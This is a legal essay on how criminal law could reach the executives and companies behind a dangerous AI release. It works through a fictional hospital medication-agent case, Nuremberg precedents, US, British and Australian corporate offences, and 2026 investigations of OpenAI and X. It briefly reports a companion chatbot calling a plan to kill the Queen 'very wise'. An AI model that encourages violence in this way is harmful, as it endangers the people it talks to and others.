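As head of Germany's central bank, Hjalmar Schacht sent Hitler a report from its directors in 1939 that urged drastic cuts in arms spending. The directors objected because the spending would cause inflation, not because the war would be wrong. Hitler dismissed Schacht that year. The judges acquitted him because the evidence did not prove that he knew of the plans for aggressive war, so they never had to decide whether an economic objection was enough to excuse him.

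For an offence based on recklessness, an objector's motive should not matter. A finance director who tries to stop the hospital agent's release because lawsuits would be expensive has still tried to stop patients being exposed to the risk. The excuse should depend on whether the person used the power they had to oppose the release and whether they later helped it go ahead.

*Recorded dissent* is the easiest form of objection. If a memo were always enough, careful executives would write one before every risky release and then carry on. A memo should count for more if it clearly explained the danger to somebody who could act on it, and for little if its writer later promoted the release or reassured the people who were worried. The Ministries judges took a similar view when they held that silent disapproval was no defence to action.

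*Refusal to sign* is stronger, especially when the release requires the signature. For a board member, the closest equivalent is voting against the release. If the majority approves it anyway, that member has already used their vote, and the law should not require them to sabotage the company. They would lose the protection if they then helped mislead a regulator about the danger.

*Resignation* may hinder nothing, even though it looks like the most principled response. A head of safety who leaves quietly can make a dangerous release easier, because their successor may be more willing to approve it. Resigning should end a person's responsibility for later decisions but not excuse what they had already done. The law should not require resignation from someone who can do more good by staying and arguing.

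*Reporting outside the company* may be the most effective way to stop a release, and it carries the greatest personal risk. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers, but a medication agent that kills patients one at a time would not meet its threshold. After the Tempe crash, Uber set up an internal channel through which, the NTSB reports, any employee of the self-driving division could raise a safety concern and ask for testing to stop. Such a channel lets staff object without breaching confidentiality, but managers can ignore the request.

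Confidentiality rules make outside reporting harder to judge. Suppose a developer dismisses a safety researcher for discussing a model's test results with an outside evaluator. The company says the researcher broke its rules on sensitive information, while the researcher says talking to the evaluator was part of the job.

If the company is right, it may legitimately forbid safety staff to share some of the information they hold, and a court should not make leaking it a condition of acquittal for an AI offence. If the researcher is right, staff could be dismissed even for contacting an evaluator as part of their job. Either way, a legislature that expected policy-setters to report outside the company would first have to give them a lawful channel and protect them when they used it.

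Lawmakers would also have to decide who must prove dissent. The High Command judges treated hindrance as evidence that the defendant lacked criminal intent, which suggests that the prosecution should have to disprove a claim of dissent. The British Act has a workable version of this rule for users who say that the car failed to deal safely with a missed handover. The user need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. An executive could likewise produce a memo or a vote recording the objection, and the prosecutor would have to show that the objection was a sham or that the executive later abandoned it.

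### Four people in the hospital case

The table covers a case in which the agent's release was a manifest breach. It separates the proposed offence of setting a dangerous policy from ordinary offences based on a person's own conduct, such as manslaughter.

| Person | Offence of setting the policy | Ordinary offences |
|---|---|---|
| Head of safety | Possibly, if the release needed their signature; probably not if the signature only recorded a decision already made | Only if they did something further, such as hiding test results |
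| Engineer | No | Only if the danger of switching off the warnings was plain to them |
| Hospital manager | Not for the developer's policy, but possibly for the hospital's | Possibly, if they knew that staffing was too low for proper checks |
| Pharmacist | No | Only if they approved the order deliberately or with gross carelessness |

The head of safety's case depends on whether the release required their signature. If the developer's rules required it, they could have stopped the release by refusing to sign, so advising a delay and then signing was less than they could have done. Their defence would be stronger if they had signed only after the chief executive promised to fix the errors before the hospital started using the agent. If the signature was a formality, the memo was probably their only means of resistance, and a court should treat it as evidence in their favour even though it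 also proves that they knew of the danger.

The engineer resembles Hans Fritzsche, who ran the radio division of the Nazi propaganda ministry. According to the United Nations review, the first Nuremberg tribunal found that Fritzsche did not control propaganda policy and was never important enough to attend the meetings at which Hitler's circle planned the wars. It acquitted him on the aggression count. An engineer who carries out an instruction has even less say over policy than Fritzsche had.

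For ordinary offences, the engineer's defence depends on what they understood. Switching off warnings for borderline doses can be reasonable, because staff who see too many warnings start to ignore them all. An engineer who believed this was the purpose did nothing obviously wrong. One who knew that those warnings were catching lethal doses would have a much weaker defence, since even soldiers cannot defend themselves by citing a plainly unlawful order.

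The hospital manager is a follower only in relation to the developer. Inside the hospital, the manager may have chosen to use the agent and set the number of pharmacists who would check it. Their guilt would depend on what they knew. If the developer had concealed the error rate, the manager could reasonably have relied on its assurances at first. Like the chief executive's trust in the pharmacists, that excuse would no longer hold if staff reported the dangerous orders that reached patients and the manager changed neither the agent nor the staffing.

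An investigation would probably start with the pharmacist, who approved the order that killed the patient. If they read the order and missed the error in the half minute they had, the hospital's arrangements made that kind of mistake likely, and a criminal charge would be hard to justify. If they had been approving orders in batches without opening them, their conduct would be closer to that of Vasquez, who was supposed to watch the road and did not. Prosecutors could then charge the pharmacist for approving orders unread and the chief executive for the release.

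## Existing criminal rules that reach company leaders

A prosecutor who wants to charge the chief executive over the medication agent might not need an offence modelled on aggression. Several legal systems already punish senior people for what goes wrong in the organisations they run, and some of their rules do not apply to subordinates. What the aggression model adds depends on how much of its structure these rules already contain.

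### Dotterweich and Park: the power to prevent

In the United States, the responsible corporate officer doctrine makes senior officers guilty of certain regulatory offences because they had the power to prevent them. The Supreme Court developed it in two cases under federal food and drug law.

Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and repackaged them. The jury could not agree on a verdict for the company, but it convicted Dotterweich of shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs, although he had played no personal part in the shipments. In 1943 the US Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. The majority held that the offence covered anyone with a "responsible share" in the transaction, but declined to define who had such a share and left that to prosecutors, trial judges and juries. Five years later, the judges in the High Command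 case similarly left the boundary of the policy level undefined.

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found signs of rats in its Baltimore warehouse, wrote to Park, and found more when they returned. Park said that he had passed the matter to subordinates he trusted and could have done nothing more constructive. But he had received a similar warning earlier about a warehouse in Philadelphia, so he had reason to doubt that delegation was working. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld his conviction because his position gave him the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct the violation, and he had not done so. He was fined $50 on each of five counts.

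As Slabe explains, the officer can be guilty without having performed the act or known of it, but can defend the charge by showing that they were powerless to prevent it. The doctrine does not exclude followers, and an employee who personally ships adulterated food can be guilty too.

The doctrine also needs an underlying offence, just as the leadership clause needs an underlying wrong. The Californian and New York AI statutes do not supply one, since their penalties are civil. Food and drug law might, if the medication agent counts as a medical device and the developer sold it without a required clearance. The chief executive could then be guilty even without proof that they had read the test results. This may be the easiest conviction to obtain against anyone in the hospital case. But the penalty would be light, at most a year in prison for a first offence without intent to defraud, and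 it would punish the missing clearance rather than the decision to expose patients to dangerous doses.

A legislature could not simply raise the penalty to match the harm. Slabe notes that the Supreme Court has largely limited criminal liability without fault to regulatory offences with modest penalties, and presumes that an offence requires fault when its penalty and stigma are severe.

### The decision that causes a bank to fail

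Britain has an offence that looks much more like a crime of policy. After the bank failures of 2008, Parliament passed the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013. Under section 36, prosecutors must prove four things against a senior manager of a bank:

1. The manager took or agreed to a decision about how the bank would carry on its business, or failed to take steps that they could have taken to prevent it.
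2. At the time, the manager was aware of a risk that carrying out the decision might cause the bank to fail.
3. The manager's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position.
4. Carrying out the decision did cause the bank to fail.

The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. The section has no separate defence, because a manager who took a reasonable risk does not meet the third condition.

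The offence already has most features of the aggression model. It punishes a decision about how to run the business, only people near the top can commit it, and cashiers and traders who carry out the decision are not guilty. Its mental element is also close to the one that suits AI cases, because it requires awareness of a risk and conduct that was badly unreasonable. This is a lower standard than the near-certainty that the Rome Statute normally requires.

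The words "agreed to" also cover committee decisions, so a director who voted for a ruinous lending policy cannot escape liability by arguing that it would have passed anyway. A director who voted against the policy did not agree to it, but must still have taken whatever steps they could to prevent it. A head of safety who advised delaying a release and then signed the release record would have difficulty arguing either that they did not agree to the release or that they did what they could to prevent it.

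Section 36 has two features that an AI statute should probably not copy. First, it applies only to managers whose appointments financial regulators must approve in advance. This gives fair warning, but it leaves out an unapproved shareholder who dominates the board, and AI developers have no equivalent list of approved managers. Second, nobody commits the offence until a bank fails. Banks usually fail after years of decisions by many people, and a prosecutor has to show that one of those decisions caused the failure. The link between an overdose and the release of a medication agent would usually be easier to prove, but an AI offence that required a catastrophe would have the same weakness.

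### Workplace manslaughter in Australia

Several Australian states and territories have created a special offence for deaths at work. Slabe, who led the introduction of such offences as a policy adviser in Australia, says they exposed employers to fines in the tens of millions and officers to as much as 25 years in prison.

Victoria's workplace manslaughter offence took effect in July 2020. An employer or company officer commits it by causing a death through a negligent breach of certain safety duties. The negligence must be gross, meaning that the conduct fell far short of what a reasonable person would have done and involved a high risk of death, serious injury or serious illness. The accused need not have noticed the danger.

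Volunteers cannot commit the offence, and employees can commit it only if they are also officers. Both remain liable for common-law manslaughter and for breaching their own safety duties. The crime of aggression excludes followers in the same way, though the Victorian legislature did not need the Nuremberg judgments to arrive at this rule.

The main difference is that the Victorian offence punishes a breach of duty whether or not anyone made a policy. A director who personally leaves a trench unsupported can be guilty of it. If the fictional hospital were in Victoria, its safety duties would extend to its patients, so its officers might be held responsible for the staffing of the pharmacy. The developer's officers would be harder to convict, because a prosecutor would first have to show that supplying the software gave the developer one of the listed duties.

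### Command responsibility

Coco divides command responsibility into three elements. The superior must have had effective control over the people who committed the crime, must have known or had reason to know of it, and must have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it. Lawyers still dispute whether the Rome Statute also requires the superior's failure to have contributed to the crime.

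The rule can apply to business leaders. In 2000 the international tribunal for Rwanda convicted Alfred Musema, the director of a tea factory, of genocide, partly because he had failed to prevent or punish crimes by factory employees under his control. Unlike the law of aggression, the rule does not excuse subordinates, and it makes a leader liable only if they are guilty.

That dependence is a problem when the harm comes from an AI system. Scharf and Bazzy would treat the system as a "digital subordinate" and adapt a commander's three traditional duties to it. Training a subordinate would mean designing, testing and updating the system so that it complies with the law. Preventing violations would mean monitoring the system and being able to stop it. The duty to discipline would apply to the people behind the system, since punishing software achieves nothing. Commanders would also have to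 look for reasonably available information and could not just accept assurances.

Their example shows why this is attractive. They report that Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, came into wide use when it identified targets correctly 90% of the time. An officer who approves a system with that accuracy knows roughly how often it will be wrong, as the medication agent's developer did.

Coco doubts that the proposal fits existing law. An AI system cannot form a guilty mind, so when it acts alone, no subordinate has committed a crime that the superior could have prevented. Controlling a weapon also differs from controlling people. Coco imagines a general who sends an autonomous weapon into a city despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before. If the weapon then attacks a school, Coco finds it unclear whether command responsibility would apply. Command responsibility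 applies more easily when human subordinates misuse an AI system and their superior lets them.

The Rome Statute also makes this rule harder to use against AI executives. Scharf and Bazzy rely on the "should have known" standard, but Article 28 applies it only to military commanders and people effectively acting as such. A civilian superior must have known of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. Most executives are civilians, so prosecutors would have to meet this stricter test. Scharf and Bazzy want judges to adapt the rule without new legislation, but a defendant would surely object that this extends a crime by analogy, which the Statute forbids.

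Coco mentions a more promising possibility, treating a superior's failure to act as a separate offence rather than as participation in someone else's crime. The prosecution might then no longer need a guilty subordinate. Coco cautions that this could require significant legal development. Such an offence would resemble the company offences some countries have already adopted.

### Routes that charge the company

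Under the British "failure to prevent" offences, a company is guilty if a person acting for it commits bribery or fraud, or facilitates tax evasion, unless the company had reasonable procedures to stop it. The fraud offence, in section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, applies to large organisations. Slabe explains that the prosecution must prove that an associated person committed fraud intending to benefit the organisation. The organisation must then prove, on the balance of probabilities, that its procedures were reasonable in all the circumstances.

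Slabe's August 2026 proposal adapts this template to AI. A developer would have to prove its precautions once its system had caused enough harm. The AI system's conduct takes the place of the employee's fraud, and the prosecution need not show that the system's conduct matches the elements of any crime. Slabe calls this in substance "a negligence offense with the onus of persuasion reversed" and expects a trial to become a public examination of the company's safeguards. In the hospital case, the developer would have to explain why it did not wait the eight weeks and why it switched off the warnings.

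The American scholar Mihailis Diamantis would instead change the rule on whose conduct counts as the company's. According to Slabe, Diamantis argues that when a firm controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the law should treat the system's conduct as the firm's own, as if the system were an employee. Courts would infer the firm's state of mind from patterns of injurious conduct. The proposal is attractive because every existing corporate offence would then cover AI. Slabe has two main objections. The first is that the rule ignores the quality of the company's precautions, so a careful developer is as guilty as a careless one. The second is that a pattern may be hard to prove, since investigating how AI agents behaved is complex and expensive. The second objection is weaker in the hospital case, because 28 dangerous orders in two weeks make a fairly clear pattern, though it is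 a pattern of error and not of anything resembling intent.

The legal scholar Elise Bant developed the Australian idea of "systems intentionality", which Krook applies to AI developers. It assumes that a company that adopts a system of conduct normally intends what the system is suited to produce. The best illustration is the case of an Australian college that knew some of its recruiting agents behaved badly. In 2015 it removed two safeguards from its enrolment process, including a telephone call to confirm that people recruited by the agents wanted to enrol. Enrolments rose, and many people acquired student debts for courses they never took. In 2024 Australia's High Court upheld findings that the college had acted unconscionably and that its acting chief executive had been knowingly concerned in its conduct.

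That was a civil case, so it does not establish how a criminal court would reason. But its facts closely resemble those of the hospital case, where somebody at the developer had the dose warnings switched off. They also suggest that a company and an executive can both be at fault, because the same decision to remove a safeguard can be evidence against each.

### The rules side by side

The table compares the rules with the aggression model in the form that seems most workable for AI, with recklessness as the mental element.

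| Rule | Who can be guilty | For what | Fault | Defence | Are subordinates excused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression model | People who control a deployment policy | Setting a policy that is a manifest breach of a duty of care | Recklessness | A justified risk, or real opposition to the policy | Yes, from this offence |
| Responsible corporate officer (US) | Officers with power to prevent the violation | A regulatory offence in the business | None | The officer was powerless | No |
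| Section 36 (UK) | Approved senior managers of banks | A decision that causes the bank to fail | Awareness of the risk, and conduct far below the expected standard | None beyond disputing these elements | Yes |
| Workplace manslaughter (Victoria) | Employers and company officers | A breach of safety duty that causes death | Gross negligence | None beyond disputing these elements | Yes, unless they are officers |
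| Command responsibility (civilians) | Superiors with effective control | Failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes | Knowledge, or conscious disregard of clear information | They took all necessary and reasonable measures | No |
| Failure to prevent fraud (UK) | Large organisations | Fraud by a person acting for them | None on the organisation's part | Reasonable procedures | No, the person who committed the fraud is liable for it |
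| Slabe's proposal | Companies that develop and deploy AI | Harm above a threshold caused by the system | None for the prosecution to prove | Reasonable precautions and due diligence | The offence covers no individuals |
| Diamantis's proposal | Companies that control and benefit from an AI system | Whatever offence the system's conduct amounts to | Inferred from patterns of conduct | The usual defences to that offence | The rule concerns only the company |
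| Systems intentionality (Australia) | Companies | Whatever wrong the company's system of conduct amounts to | Inferred from that system | The usual defences to that wrong | The rule concerns only the company |

Section 36 is the closest match. A legislature could turn it into an AI offence by requiring serious injury instead of the bank's failure, and the new offence would not need to mention aggression. The British rules on self-driving cars also reach senior managers, but for misleading the government about safety, not for setting a dangerous policy.

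The aggression model differs from that benchmark in two ways. It tests the power a person actually had, which matters in an industry without approved posts. It also separates the wrongfulness of the policy from the damage it happened to cause, so a court could in principle convict before anyone had died. Other rules also consider actual power, since Park's case depended on the authority to correct a violation and command responsibility depends on effective control. But none of the personal rules combines a test of actual power, an exemption for those who lack it, and a serious mental element.

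### Should the law punish the company or the person?

Convicting a company condemns it in public. Slabe adds that a conviction can support an order to withdraw a model, which no sentence on an individual can do. Convicting the company is also more accurate than convicting an individual when thousands of people contributed to a failure and none of them knew enough to be blamed. But it would fit the hospital case poorly if the chief executive had read the test results, heard the advice to wait and released the agent anyway, because shareholders would pay for a choice that one identifiable person made.

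Fines also have a limit as a deterrent. Suppose that releasing the agent eight weeks early is worth $40 million to the developer, which expects only a one in ten chance of conviction if something goes wrong. The fine would have to exceed $400 million for its expected cost to outweigh the gain. A developer worth less than that could not pay, and a court that bankrupted it would also punish its staff and customers. The American scholar John Coffee called this the "deterrence trap" in 1981, and *Operational Agency* notes that lawyers still argue over whether money can adequately punish a company. A prison sentence avoids the trap because an executive cannot pass it on to shareholders or an insurer.

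But it does not raise the low chance of conviction, and cases against individuals are generally harder to prove. A prosecutor has to find the person who decided and show what that person knew. Slabe's offence removes both tasks and places the burden of proof on the party that holds the records. Reversing the burden is easier to justify for a company than for an individual who may go to prison. Park's rule makes cases against individuals easy to prove, but only by not requiring the proof of fault that would justify a heavy sentence.

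The two approaches could work in sequence, much as the Nuremberg judges dealt with Germany's guilt before that of individuals. Convicting the company under an offence like Slabe's could establish that the release was unreasonable, and a second court could then decide who was responsible for it. The finding about Germany bound the later American tribunals, but the company's conviction should not bind an executive in the second trial, because the company may have pleaded guilty for commercial reasons, or failed to prove its precautions in a trial that the executive had no right to join.

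### How often prosecutors use the personal offences

Prosecutors have used most of these rules rarely, and seldom against the leaders of large organisations.

Section 36 has been in force since March 2016 with no publicly known prosecution, so no jury has had to decide what falls "far below" the standard expected of a bank's senior managers. The lack of prosecutions is weak evidence that the law doesn't work, since few British banks have failed in that time and a law may influence behaviour without a trial.

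The International Criminal Court has convicted only one person under Article 28, Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2016. The appeal judges acquitted him two years later by three votes to two. The majority thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of a commander whose troops were in another country. An executive whose system runs in thousands of hospitals would make a similar argument.

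US prosecutors have brought a few prominent cases under the Park doctrine. Three executives at the company that made the painkiller OxyContin pleaded guilty in 2007 and received probation. Two executives of an egg producer were sentenced to three months in prison each after a salmonella outbreak, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

Victoria secured its first workplace manslaughter conviction in February 2024, more than three years after the law took effect. A stonemasonry company pleaded guilty after a forklift overturned and killed a worker, and the trial judge fined it A$1.3 million. Its sole director received a two-year community correction order for a lesser officer's offence. In Queensland, which has a similar law, the first individual convicted of industrial manslaughter was a small business owner whose forklift dropped a generator on a friend. He was sentenced to five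 years in prison, suspended after 18 months. Both men had been driving the forklifts themselves. Laws meant for people who run companies were therefore first applied to leaders who were also operating the equipment, the kind of case in which guilt is easiest to prove.

The pattern extends beyond these offences. Brandon Garrett's *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015) examined settlements in which American federal prosecutors agreed not to pursue a case against a company. Between 2001 and 2014, prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of the cases settled this way, and most of those charged were not the company's top officers. In Britain, Rolls-Royce agreed in 2017 to pay £497 million over bribery, and two years later the Serious Fraud Office closed its investigation of individuals without charging anyone.

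The evidence on deterrence gives limited support to any of these offences. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of several dozen studies of corporate crime and found mixed evidence for single measures, such as a new law or a punishment, and a clearer effect where authorities used several together. The studies concern areas such as pollution and workplace safety, which have inspectors and well-established rules. An AI offence without inspectors to enforce it might change little, whether it was aimed at companies or their chief executives.

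### Enforcement against AI developers in December 2026

At least two criminal investigations of AI developers are public, one in Florida and one in France. Neither is known to have led to a trial.

Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI concerns a shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025 that killed two people and injured five. The accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, had used OpenAI's ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's Office announced the investigation on 21 April 2026 in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). Uthmeier's theory is based on accomplice liability, since Florida law treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy but denied responsibility, and said it had shared information with the police.

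The subpoena covers OpenAI's policies on users who threaten harm and on reporting crimes to the police, along with charts of its executives and senior managers on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. According to News From The States, the aim is partly to learn who designed and enforced the company's internal policies. A prosecutor applying the aggression model would want the same documents.

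But identifying those people would not be enough for the charge Uthmeier has in mind. An accomplice in Florida must have intended the crime to happen, and nothing made public suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting. In an English case, a chatbot encouraged a crime and no company was charged. Krook recounts that Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen, and the chatbot replied that this was "very wise". The judge who sentenced Chail in 2023 accepted that this encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but did not focus on the liability of the company behind the chatbot.

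The French investigation reaches individual leaders more directly. It began with complaints in January 2025, according to Tech Policy Press, and concerns the social network X and Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Parquet de Paris (2026), the public prosecutor's office, lists suspected offences that include distributing AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent and using Grok to deny crimes against humanity. On 7 May 2026 prosecutors asked investigating judges to place three companies, Musk and X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino under formal investigation. That step requires serious or consistent evidence that a person may have taken part in an offence, but it is not a finding of guilt.

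Bloomberg Law's *Musk's French X Office Searched in Prosecutor's Grok, Bias Probe* (2026) reports that prosecutors had summoned Musk and Yaccarino as the "de facto managers" of the platform. That phrase refers to the power they held in practice, which the High Command judges also considered. Musk did not attend, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), and has called the case a political attack. Quartz (2026) adds that the US Justice Department told French officials in April that it would not cooperate. *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026) reports that in late August the head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section was still calling for a formal investigation of Musk. The case illustrates a practical limit on any national offence for policy-setters, because if they live abroad, prosecutors may depend on a government that does not want to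 help.

Most other enforcement is civil or has not led to any announced criminal charge. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, seeking damages and an end to practices that the state considers unfair and dangerous. *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026) reports that on 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop the company developing new models until it adopted more safety measures. Other states have since brought civil suits. Altman could lose Florida's lawsuit without being convicted of a crime, and the state does not have to prove its claims beyond reasonable doubt.

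Regulators have also demanded information. By June, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). Alabama subpoenaed the company under consumer-protection law in August, after the Hugging Face intrusion. California opened an investigation into the same incident in September and then served an investigative subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law and cannot itself bring criminal charges, is investigating OpenAI and other developers.

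Some criminal prosecutors have so far asked for changes to deployment policy without charging anyone with a crime. On 3 December, 21 of them, including all five New York City district attorneys, wrote to AI companies about chatbots and gun violence. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) describes the safeguards they requested, which include human review of high-risk conversations and referral of serious threats to the police. The letters may matter later, because a company that has received a specific warning will find it harder to say that it was unaware of the risk.

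Florida may go further. In September Uthmeier proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI products play a part in crimes. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that the targets would include companies with "practical control" over a system's design, training, deployment and safety settings. The phrase resembles the Rome Statute's leadership clause, but the proposal covers companies rather than individuals, and it does not limit liability to those in control, since merely owning or distributing the product could also be enough. The penalties would include fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and suspension of business in the state. Legislators cannot consider the plan before March 2027 unless Florida calls a special session.

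Uthmeier acknowledged that "you can't lock up a company behind bars", and WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reports that investigators are examining what executives designed, intended and knew. According to The Capitolist (2026), his office did not publish the full text of his proposal or the level of knowledge or intent that prosecutors would have to prove. If the law requires intent, most developers will have the defence that FedEx had over its customers' parcels. If it requires no fault, a developer could be convicted over a crime none of its staff could have foreseen.
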